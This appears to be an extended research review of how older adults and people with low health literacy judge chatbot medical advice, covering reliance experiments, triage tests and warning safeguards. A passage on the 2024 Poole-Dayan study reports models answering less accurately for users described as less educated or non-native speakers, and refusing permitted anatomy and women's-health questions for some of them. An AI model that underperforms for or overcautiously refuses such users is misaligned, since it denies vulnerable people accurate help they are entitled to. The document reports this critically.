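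The app suggested the right answer to 20 questions and a wrong answer to 10. Its first error came at question eight, to give people time to build trust. The researchers had warned participants that the app wasn't always reliable, and after each question the screen showed whether they had answered correctly. They could agree with a suggestion, disagree and choose another answer, or first "peek" at the alternatives. Peeking took 30 seconds, to imitate the trouble of asking a friend or a doctor.

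The app helped both age groups about equally. Older participants got 54% of the questions right on their own and 66% with the doctor version, while the students got 49% and 65%. But a participant who agreed with every suggestion would have scored 67%, so on average neither group gained anything by questioning the app.

Older people with the doctor version did question its suggestions. Pak and colleagues scored each response from 1 (disagreed at once) to 4 (agreed at once), and this group averaged 3.34. If they rarely peeked before deciding, they agreed with about 78% of suggestions. Their disagreements must have done about as much harm as good, because they rejected some good suggestions or replaced bad ones with other wrong answers.

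The photograph of the doctor raised the students' trust from 4.46 to 5.40 out of 7 but left older people's trust at just over 5. Yet both groups relied more on the version with the photograph, and older people's average reliance score rose from 3.09 to 3.34. Asking older people only how much they trusted the app would have missed this effect.

The published results don't show whether older people adjusted their reliance when the app erred, because Pak and colleagues averaged responses over all 30 questions without separating right suggestions from wrong ones or early questions from late ones. That also makes it impossible to calculate discrimination (d') or acceptance bias (c). Participants agreed with 80% of suggestions when their trust in the app was at least as high as their confidence in their own answer, and with only 34% when it was lower. However, they gave both ratings after choosing,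 so some may have been justifying their choice.

### Pills, luggage and self-driving cars

Other experiments did examine how people of different ages respond to errors, and their results conflict.

*A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users*, by Ho, Kiff and colleagues, describes the most worrying experiment, an earlier one by Ho in which a computer reminded people which pills to take, when, and how many. Sometimes the computer failed to remind them or told them the wrong dose. Older people trusted it more than younger people did, and were more likely to miss a dose when no reminder came and to take the wrong dose when the computer told them to. These errors were most common when the computer was highly reliable, but they were still common when it was right only 67.5% of the time.

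Ho and colleagues suspect that the cause was working memory. Inattention seems less likely, because the older people checked the system more often than the younger ones. Someone who can't keep the pill schedule in mind has nothing to compare the reminder with, however often they look at it. A chatbot user of any age who never knew the correct dose also has nothing to compare the chatbot's advice with.

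Two other experiments suggest that older people are slower to adjust. In *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019), older and younger people trusted a self-driving car about equally on average, but younger people lowered their trust more when it failed. Ho and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people had to find faults in three machines, one of which caused 60% of the faults. Younger people learned to check that machine first, but older people did not.

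There is also evidence that older people adjust well. Sanchez, Calcaterra and Tran, in *Automation in the Home*, cite a 2004 experiment in which older people relied on automated displays as much as younger people and were better at noticing when the displays became less reliable. Their own study used a kitchen aid that counted ingredients but lagged about 15 seconds behind the cook. In early results, older cooks were more likely than younger ones to change their routine to suit the aid, for example by adding half of an ingredient and starting on another while the count caught up. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* (2022), a study of signals that automated vehicles show to pedestrians, older participants trusted the signals more than younger ones did. Trust fell after malfunctions, and the drop was not significantly smaller in the older group.

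One experiment points to underreliance. McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, had 45 younger and 45 older adults search X-ray images of luggage, some with the help of an automated aid. The aid flagged 90% of the bags it should have and 25% of those it shouldn't have, a sensitivity (d') of about 2. It improved the younger adults' ability to tell these bags apart but not the older adults', apparently because the older adults made too little use of its advice. Yet the two groups gave similar estimates of the aid's reliability, according to Sanchez and colleagues.

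Ho and colleagues propose that older people rely too much on automation only when they have too much to do at once. They cite two studies in which people did no more than two tasks at a time and age made no difference. In a flight simulation with three simultaneous tasks, older people missed more of the automation's failures than younger people did, and in the medication experiment they found the work harder. Ho and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it rests on few studies. If it is right, an older person might judge a two-sentence answer about dry skin as well as anyone, but struggle to check a long reply about how a new medicine interacts with five others.

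All of this evidence applies only partly to chatbots. A passenger can usually see that a self-driving car has made a mistake, and the diabetes app's users learned after every question whether it had been wrong. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice at home may never find out that it was wrong, in which case the error can't lower their trust.

### Ninety answers from doctors and GPT-3

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that people had asked doctors on HealthTap, a telemedicine website. NEJM AI published the research in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. GPT-3 is an early OpenAI model, and much better ones have long since replaced it. After four doctors judged GPT-3's answers, the researchers selected 30 with high accuracy and 30 with low accuracy, along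 with 30 answers written by HealthTap's doctors.

The three experiments had 300 participants, about 100 in each, and everyone read ten of the questions, each with an answer. In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. In the second, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who had written them. The table shows their average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5 except in the first row.

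| | Doctors' answers | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants judged 95% of GPT-3's more accurate answers valid, and 87% of its less accurate ones. If judging an answer valid counts as accepting it, d' is about 0.5 and c is about −1.4, so participants were nearly as accepting as Ruth, the imaginary user who accepted 95% of everything. They were also almost as willing to follow the less accurate advice as the more accurate advice.

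One example shows why they struggled. A patient with air trapped under the skin asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix it. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A reader who saw only GPT-3's answer would have had little reason to doubt it.

Participants may have judged the answers better than the d' of 0.5 suggests, because some of the "low accuracy" answers they accepted were probably acceptable. An answer could get that label even if three of the four doctors rating it said "maybe" and the fourth said it was accurate. These doctors also knew that a machine had written the answers, which seems to have made them harsher. Six other doctors, who judged answers without knowing who had written them, found GPT-3's about as accurate as those from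 HealthTap.

Participants may have preferred GPT-3's answers to the doctors' more for their writing than for their medical content. They found the doctors' answers harder to understand, and some of those answers were carelessly written. One, about taping fingers for American football, contained several spelling mistakes.

The third experiment labeled the answers as coming from a doctor, AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. People trusted GPT-3's more accurate answers more when these were labeled as coming from a doctor, but the labels made no clear difference to their trust in its less accurate answers.

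Participants were mainly between 18 and 49 and were imagining someone else's problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about older people. It does lend some support to the hypothesis that everyone is miscalibrated, since fairly young people who were used to the Internet also did badly.

### Fifteen scenarios

Denecke and Gabarron used newer answers, and their participants did much better. In August 2025 they showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. They had an AI tool write the exchanges, ten with right answers and five with wrong ones. Accuracy was the strongest predictor of trust, which averaged about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the answer was wrong. Even so, between 11% and 36% of people judged each wrong answer accurate.

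| Wrong answer about | Tone | Judged accurate | Neutral | Judged inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | Tentative | 36% | 23% | 42% |
| Chest pain | Tentative | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Rash | Confident | 22% | 20% | 58% |
| Child with high fever | Confident | 17% | 11% | 71% |
| Heartburn | Confident | 11% | 12% | 77% |

Overall, participants judged 75% of the right answers and 23% of the wrong ones to be accurate. If only those judgements count as acceptance, d' is about 1.4 and c is close to 0. If neutral responses also count, the shares rise to 86% and 42%, d' is 1.3 and c is −0.45. Discrimination hardly changes, but participants look evenly balanced under the first definition and inclined to accept answers under the second. At home, someone who feels neutral about an answer still has to decide what to do, and may well follow the advice if it is "rest and drink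 more water".

People most often accepted the two wrong answers that were worded tentatively. One of these suggested that a headache was "probably just eye strain or dehydration". By contrast, the answer about heartburn told the user to ignore it because heartburn is "never dangerous", a claim sweeping enough to make many people suspicious. Mild false reassurance may be harder to catch than a flat denial of danger, but five wrong answers are too few to separate the effect of tone from that of subject.

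People also seem to judge advice partly by how well it fits common sense. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), about 1,500 people judged advice from a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. Both the source and the intuitiveness of the advice affected how credible they found it. An experiment that used only outlandish errors could therefore make almost any group seem good at spotting wrong advice.

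The order of the scenarios probably helped Denecke and Gabarron's participants. Everyone saw them in the same order, with three in a row about each problem, and the wrong answer was always the second of the three. People had therefore just read a right answer about the same symptom, which a chatbot user at home would not have done. The researchers also decided which answers were accurate without having a clinician check them.

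The researchers found no link between trust and either age or self-rated health literacy, but only six participants rated their health literacy as low and only 19 were 55 or over. The results do suggest that overall trust doesn't rise much by the late fifties, since the 95% confidence interval for people aged 55 and over runs from 0.7 points less trust in the answers to 0.2 points more than for those under 25. The researchers recruited only people aged 18 to 65, so we can learn little from the results about people of 75.

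A larger sample would not have fixed a more basic problem with the analysis. Denecke and Gabarron tested whether older or less literate people gave higher ratings across all 15 answers, which is close to asking about acceptance bias. They did not test whether these people were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that older people trusted each of the ten right answers half a point less than younger people did, and each of the five wrong answers a full point more. The differences would cancel out exactly:

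10 × (−0.5) + 5 × 1 = 0

The analysis would find no effect of age, even though the older people were much worse at spotting errors. To detect that difference, researchers would have to test for an interaction, meaning whether accuracy affects trust less in one group than in another. The same applies to health literacy.

Several experiments recruited older people but did not test how well those participants caught errors. In *Effects of communication style, anthropomorphic setting and individual differences on older adults*, Zhong and Ma (2022) had 106 people with an average age of 72 talk about their health with a voice assistant. They compared a sociable style with a businesslike one and measured trust, acceptance and mental workload. The fictional assistant Robin, which older Americans judged in 2026, never made a mistake, and neither did the chatbot in the trial of safety cues among Chinese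 adults aged 60 and over.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could help to choose between the four hypotheses by giving a test of 24 chatbot answers, some right and some wrong, to people who differ in age, health literacy and experience with chatbots. Two age groups (40 to 55, and 70 and over), two levels of health literacy (low and adequate), and use or non-use of chatbots for health would give eight groups. To include people who are uneasy online, researchers would have to recruit through clinics, libraries and adult reading classes, and visit some participants at home. They should measure health literacy with a test such as the Newest Vital Sign. Short tests of memory and medical knowledge would help to show why a group did badly.

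With about 120 people in each group, or 960 in all, a comparison of any two groups would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference of 0.3 in average d'. This assumes that people's true d' varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. For people with no acceptance bias, a fall in d' from 1.5 to 1.2 would raise both the overreliance and underreliance rates from about 23% to 27%. A smaller difference would probably not justify a safeguard for one group alone.

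Doctors should judge the answers beforehand without knowing their source. Researchers would drop any answer the doctors disagreed on, to avoid the "maybe" answers that make Shekar and colleagues' results hard to interpret. The wrong answers should include believable errors as well as crude ones. Each person should see only one answer per symptom, in random order, and get no feedback until the end. An extra group could judge the same texts laid out as printed leaflets. If that group made as many mistakes, the difficulty would lie in judging medical advice in general rather than chatbots.

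Making half of the answers wrong gives the most precise estimate of d', but people who see that many errors may become warier than they would be at home. One solution is to randomly assign half of each group to see 12 wrong answers out of 24 and the other half to see four. Comparing the two halves would also show whether older people become more cautious when an assistant is less reliable, which remained unclear after the diabetes experiment.

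The main outcome should be what people decide to do after each answer. They could follow the advice, reject it, or ring a pharmacist and wait a few minutes. The pharmacist option would be a more realistic version of the 30-second peek, and it would show whether people check wrong answers more often than right ones. Researchers should separately report errors that could cause serious harm.

Researchers would have to compare d' and c separately for people with low health literacy and for people over 70, because the two groups may differ from everyone else in opposite directions. If d' and c were similar across all eight groups, everyone would be about equally miscalibrated, and a safeguard for everybody would make more sense than one for older people.

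To describe older people as a whole, researchers would have to weight chatbot users and non-users by their shares of the older population. Only 17% of Americans aged 65 and over use chatbots for health, so a simple average of equal-sized groups would greatly overrepresent users.

A gap between users and non-users could reflect either who chooses to use chatbots or the effect of using them. To find out which, researchers could give a random half of the non-users a chatbot and help using it for three months, then test all the non-users again with new answers. If those given the chatbot accepted more wrong answers than the rest, using it would have made them less cautious. If they accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, using it would have helped them tell the two apart.

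## Whether chatbots serve these users as reliably as others

In most experiments on wrong advice, every participant sees the same answers. At home, people word their own questions, and some may get worse answers than others. If so, those people can trust a chatbot too much even when they trust it no more than others do.

Suppose Ruth, who accepts 95% of answers whether they are right or wrong, asks a chatbot 100 questions. If it answers 80 correctly, she accepts 19 wrong answers. If it answers only 60 correctly, perhaps because she leaves out facts it needs, she accepts 38. Her overreliance rate is 95% and her d' is 0 in both cases, so neither measure reflects this doubling. Omar, who accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, has better judgement and would accept fewer wrong answers than Ruth, but his total would also double, from 6 to 12. The share of his accepted answers that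 are right would fall from 92% to 82%.

### What gets lost between the user and the chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an Oxford experiment with nearly 1,300 British adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

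The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which searches the web before answering. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
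| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose it | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a chatbot, which implies that at most about 48% of the control group named one. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the others. Across all four groups, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

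Accuracy first dropped when participants described their scenarios to the model. Given the whole scenario, a model nearly always named a relevant condition, but it did so in only about two-thirds of conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message left out information the model needed. Only seven of those 16 users supplied more later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

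The second problem was that participants had trouble telling which of the chatbots' suggestions were correct. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants' final answers named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen among the suggestions at random.

Small differences between messages could change the advice users received. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Riddle reports that Bean attributed such differences in advice largely to word choice. But only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which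 is an important warning sign. The first person left out a fact that a doctor would probably have asked about.

Some participants handled the chatbot well. One held back a symptom and later used it to test the conditions the chatbot had suggested. Others steered the conversation away from a mistake.

Bean and colleagues recorded participants' education and English fluency, but their main results don't compare people by either. One could reasonably expect larger losses among people with low health literacy, since describing symptoms takes interactive health literacy and picking out the right suggestion takes critical health literacy. The experiment doesn't establish this, though, and its participants were all volunteers from Prolific.

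### Newer models and real patients

All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Riddle that the company had since corrected some of the problems. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the Oxford models could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time, so greater knowledge alone would not close most of the gap. To do that, a newer model would have to get more information from the user or make its main point harder to miss.

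Doctors get much of the information they need for a diagnosis by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot that asks for missing facts could recover some of the information that the Oxford participants left out.

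The most encouraging recent result comes from a Google system built to take a patient's history. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, 2026), 100 adults chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The system's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its top three did in 75%. It drew far more information from real patients describing their own symptoms than the Oxford chatbots drew from people playing a part. However, the study had no control group, and each patient was about to see a doctor who could correct any mistake. It also measured the system's conclusions, whereas the larger loss in the Oxford study came afterwards, when people had to use what the chatbot had told them.

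### Spelling, tone and schooling

A chatbot may also respond differently to two people who report the same facts. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small version of Llama 3 on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about school science or common misconceptions. They put a short biography of an imaginary user before each question, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin.

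All three models answered the questions about misconceptions less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English than when there was no biography. The drop was largest for users who were both. The differences were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not statistically significant. Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused to discuss anatomy and women's health, among other subjects, with some users.

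One possible cause is that developers train models on people's ratings. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. Poole-Dayan and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also acknowledge that the user biographies in their study, most of which a language model wrote, tended towards caricature. Few people start by telling a chatbot about their schooling, although a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may pick up similar clues.

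Real messages contain more misspellings and hesitant wording. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took questions from Reddit users and from fictional cancer patients, and changed the writing but not the medical facts. They asked four models, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or referral. The table shows how much more often the advice about managing at home changed after these edits than when the researchers asked the original question again.

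| Change to the message | Advice about managing at home changed | Model wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | +7.0 points | +1.8 points |
| Extra spaces | +6.4 points | +3.1 points |
| Hesitant wording | +9.8 points | +2.3 points |
| Colourful, emotional wording | +12.9 points | +5.9 points |

Spelling mistakes made the advice less stable but seldom led to the most dangerous error, which is wrongly telling a patient to stay at home. They added about two such errors for every 100 patients. Colourful language did more harm, but there is no obvious reason to expect older people or poor readers to use it more than others.

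The same researchers also had models diagnose simulated patients in conversation. Accuracy fell by 6.5 percentage points when the text contained spelling mistakes. A user who accepted 95% of the answers would accept about six more wrong ones in every 100, which is serious but much less than Ruth's extra 19. The spelling itself may not have been to blame, because accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers put the text in capitals or changed the patient's gender. Many of the cases came from a widely used set of medical exam questions. Some of these may have been in the models' training data, in which case almost any change to the wording could have made them harder.

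A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with ten doctors and confirmed that tone matters. GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority verdict on 91.7% of the original messages, slightly more often than individual doctors did (90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10 points when the messages were rewritten in more colourful language. Most of the models tended to recommend too much care, and often did so even more after the rewriting, whereas the earlier experiment had found a shift towards too little.

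Rewriting a message can accidentally change the medical facts, so the researchers also analyzed only the cases where the doctors' majority verdict stayed the same. In these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points across changes in tone and gender, and that of two smaller models fell by 13 to 14. The doctors' accuracy barely changed. A model that sends people to a doctor unnecessarily is safer than one that keeps them at home, but the visit may cost a poor patient a day's wages. Frequent unnecessary visits may also lead her to start ignoring advice to see a doctor.

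Neither experiment used messages from people who struggle to write. A program inserted the spelling mistakes in the first, and language models rewrote the tone in both. Bean and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful with such substitutes. When they replaced their participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real people did. The 35-year-old father who reads with difficulty might dictate his question, which would avoid misspellings but could produce a long, rambling message of a kind neither experiment tested.

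Clinical phrasing can make chatbots more likely to accept false medical claims. In an experiment described in Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support*, models went along with false claims about 9% of the time when the claims were worded casually, but 46% of the time when they were written like a hospital note. An 80-year-old retired nurse who phrases an outdated belief in clinical terms might therefore be challenged less often than someone who phrases it casually.

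### ChatGPT Health and the 51.6% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks it had a reputation for missing emergencies, based on a test reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and under-triage means treating a case as less urgent than it is.

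The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with measurements such as blood test results and another without. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, and whether the message included an "anchoring" statement that might bias the assessment. This made 960 prompts. In each one, they told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). It had to choose even if it would normally have asked a question first.

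ChatGPT Health was most accurate for cases of intermediate urgency. It was right in 93% of cases that could wait a few weeks and 77% of those that needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It was right in only 35% of cases that people could safely monitor at home, where it usually recommended too much care, and it recommended too little care in 51.6% of emergencies.

That 51.6% is 33 errors in 64 answers about two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the errors. In a separate set of 128 prompts about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department every time. Across all six conditions, it under-triaged 17% of emergencies. It failed on emergencies that develop gradually, which are also the ones a worried person is most likely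 to ask a chatbot about, since someone whose face has suddenly drooped may well call an ambulance without asking.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Riddle that the test did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They gave the same scenarios to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but did not test ChatGPT Health. The table shows the results for the four emergency vignettes behind the 51.6% figure.

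| Wording of the question | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

The problem persisted under more natural conditions, although OpenAI's reply might suggest otherwise. In free text, the error rate was about the same as the original headline figure. But every one of these errors was a recommendation to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and the replies typically said to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if certain things happened. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and disagreed that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues defend their label by citing the patient's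 blood gases and breathing test, which they consider signs of approaching respiratory failure.

For people with low health literacy, the form of these replies may matter more than the letter. In about 60% of the free-text answers, the urgency depended on something the user had to check or report, such as whether blood glucose was above 250. That is sensible advice for someone who owns a glucose meter and can follow conditional instructions. But most of the low scorers in the 2006 medicine label experiment could not count out a day's tablets, so some of these users would probably struggle with a plan that has two conditions and three possible actions. Such a plan may be unsafe for them even if a doctor rates it as safe.

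People who can't supply measurements may also get less accurate answers. In free text, the six models answered correctly about 85% of the time when the message included measurements and 73% when it described only symptoms and history. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because the original test used the same correct answer with and without the measurements.

### Several illnesses and several drugs

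The patients in the emergencies that ChatGPT Health got wrong were 36 and 23 years old. Older people often have several illnesses, take several medicines and show unusual symptoms. An infection may make an 85-year-old confused with little fever, and a heart attack may cause breathlessness rather than chest pain. A chatbot that has learned mainly from descriptions of typical cases could miss such illnesses, and a user who doesn't connect her confusion with an infection may not mention the confusion.

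Some of the ChatGPT Health scenarios involved problems that are common in old age, including leg cramps in a patient with kidney disease, light-headedness after starting a water tablet, and black stools in someone who regularly took anti-inflammatory painkillers. These were among 12 borderline scenarios in which the doctors accepted either of the two most urgent of the four letters. ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer 99.5% of the time. This is good evidence that it can recognise a dangerous drug effect when the message names both the drug and the symptom, although accepting two letters made the test easier.

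A chatbot that is equally good at pharmacology for all users could still give worse advice to those with more drugs and illnesses to mention, because users have to know which ones to name. Suppose a 78-year-old woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her knee, and the answer depends on her blood thinner, kidney disease and water tablet. If she has an independent 80% chance of mentioning each one, she has only a 51% chance of mentioning all three. A younger man with the same habits and a single relevant illness would mention it 80% of the time.

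A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might account for a user's kidney disease even if she doesn't mention it. It might also assume she still takes a prescription drug she stopped last year.

According to *How user framing affects medical AI reliability*, models lose the most accuracy when the user's message leaves out examination findings or laboratory results, and less when it leaves out medical history. An older patient with several long-term illnesses probably has more such results than most people, but the results may be in a hospital file or on an online portal that she doesn't use.

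Newer models still make mistakes in serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about lung and breathing problems. The models answered many questions accurately and safely, and GPT-5.5 did best. But all three sometimes underestimated how urgently patients needed care and left out warning signs, especially in acute and high-risk cases.

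### When a less reliable chatbot still helps more

Older or less literate people could gain the most from using chatbots even if chatbots give them worse answers. Suppose a graduate makes the right decision about her symptoms 75% of the time by searching the web and 85% of the time with a chatbot. Suppose also that a man who reads poorly is right 40% of the time on his own and 70% of the time with the same chatbot. The chatbot is less reliable for him, but it leads to 30 more right decisions in every 100 for him and only 10 more for her.

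Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, argues similarly in Riddle's report that the advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's advice. But people in the Oxford control group, who used their normal sources, did at least as well as those with a chatbot. Those sources were often the NHS website, though, which is little use to someone who can't read it. The adults in the Pittsburgh reading programme mostly failed when they had to find a health website for themselves, so even a mediocre chatbot could be an improvement for them.

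A chatbot can also simplify its explanation each time the user asks, but a simpler answer may leave out something important. If a chatbot infers that a user has had little schooling, it could use shorter sentences and keep every warning, or it could become less accurate, as the models in the 2024 experiment did. To find out which happens, researchers would have to check the content of simplified answers as well as their readability.

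The gap between users may also have narrowed. The experiments on writing style and education used models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are much less capable than those researchers were testing by late 2026. On science questions, a user's stated education already affected GPT-4 less than the other two models. But even recent models depend on what the user tells them, and they cannot account for a medicine the user hasn't mentioned.

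These users may come closest to getting the same answers as everyone else when they ask a chatbot to explain something a doctor has already written. A user who photographs a hospital letter gives the chatbot the diagnosis, drug names and test results, all correctly spelled, so the answer depends much less on how well the user writes or which facts they think to mention. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor and AI researcher at Harvard, discourages people from using chatbots to decide whether they have an emergency, but told Riddle that just before or after an appointment is a good time to use one.

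## Safeguards that ask the user to check

The cheapest way to protect people from a chatbot's mistakes is to ask them to check its answers. Users then have to notice the request, understand it, find something to check the answer against, compare the two and make sense of the result. If three-quarters of users managed each step, and the steps were independent, only about 24% would complete all five (0.75 to the power of 5). But people who struggle with one step tend to struggle with the others. For example, a 35-year-old father who reads with difficulty might miss a written warning, and if he saw it, he would struggle to read the web page he needed to check the answer.

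| Safeguard | What the user must notice and understand | What the user must then do | Main obstacle for a poor reader or a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | A short line at the bottom of the screen | Decide which answers to check, and where | It gives no instructions |
| Risk explanation | Several screens about how chatbots fail | Remember the risks and apply them to a later answer | A lot of reading |
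| Stated uncertainty | What "low confidence" or "30%" means | Check the doubtful answers | Numbers and ambiguous words |
| Source links | That a small icon or number opens a web page | Find the right passage and compare it with the answer | The page is often harder to read than the answer |
| Forced pause | Why the program is making them wait | Use the time to think or check | A delay can look like a fault |
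| Teaching | A lesson, before any problem arises | Remember it months later | Getting to the lesson, though someone can give it aloud |

### A line at the bottom of the screen

ChatGPT and Gemini both show a brief disclaimer along the lines of "AI can make mistakes." Most people with weak reading skills could read a sentence that short if they noticed it. But it gives no guidance on which answers to check or how, and because it is the same under right and wrong answers, it can't help anyone tell them apart. At most, it can make people less ready to accept answers in general.

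*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on trust in AI advice, describes a randomised trial of a disclaimer that stayed on the screen. The 400 participants solved logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures, with advice from a language model. The trial also tested advice that highlighted the words the model was unsure of, and advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. All three safeguards reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the tasks, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some versions, people became more confident after relying on the advice badly. Denecke and Gabarron's result on disclaimers was also mixed.

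A disclaimer may do even less for health questions than for logic problems. People can in principle solve a logic problem themselves if a warning makes them stop and think, but thinking harder won't tell a patient the right dose of a blood thinner.

### Source labels and a reminder for people over 60

A longer reminder can at least include instructions. Yu and colleagues tested one on 200 Chinese adults aged 60 and over (average age about 67), recruited at community centres, in clinic waiting rooms and through the messaging app WeChat. Everyone saw screenshots of two chatbot answers, one about travel or services and the other about poor sleep and daytime tiredness. Half saw only the answers. The others also saw a few source labels under each answer and a note that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them, and that they should check authoritative sources and consult a professional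 where appropriate.

| | Answer only | Answer with labels and reminder | Adjusted effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to verify (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 | +0.29 (0.13 to 0.46) |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.03) |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20 | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.02) |
| Opened the source panel | 27% | 42% | Odds ratio 1.76 (0.95 to 3.27) |
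| Comprehension questions right (of 8) | 6.32 | 6.33 | −0.13 (−0.43 to 0.16) |

The additions made people somewhat more inclined to check, without confusing them. This modest gain may be partly politeness, because participants were asked whether they would use authoritative sources and professionals after reading a note that recommended them. Opening the source panel is closer to real behaviour, but the difference could be due to chance. The panel also sat below the questionnaire instead of under the answer. Opening it took a single tap, but more than half of the people who had just read a reminder to check didn't open it.

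A quarter of the participants who saw the labels did not report noticing a source prompt. In the other group, 15% reported seeing one, although they had been shown none.

About a third of participants had help from a relative or an interviewer, who could read the screen aloud, including the reminder. This makes the trial more relevant to people who read poorly than most online experiments, but it also means that some participants heard the warning from another person. Among the 134 who had no help, the gain in verification intention was 0.22 points, with an interval that just included zero (−0.03 to 0.46). The smaller sample may be the only reason for the uncertainty, but it matters for older people who use a chatbot alone at home and have nobody to read the reminder to them.

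The effect was about the same at every level of digital literacy, though participants rated their own literacy. More seriously, none of the AI's answers was wrong, so the trial can't show whether the reminder helped anyone catch an error.

The source labels could mislead people. They had names such as "authoritative source A" but did not refer to any real source. Yu and colleagues kept them generic to avoid implying that somebody had verified the answers, but a reader could easily take "authoritative" to mean that somebody had. A program could put the same labels under a fabricated dose. In Schlicker and colleagues' terms, the label is an easily detected cue that has nothing to do with reliability.

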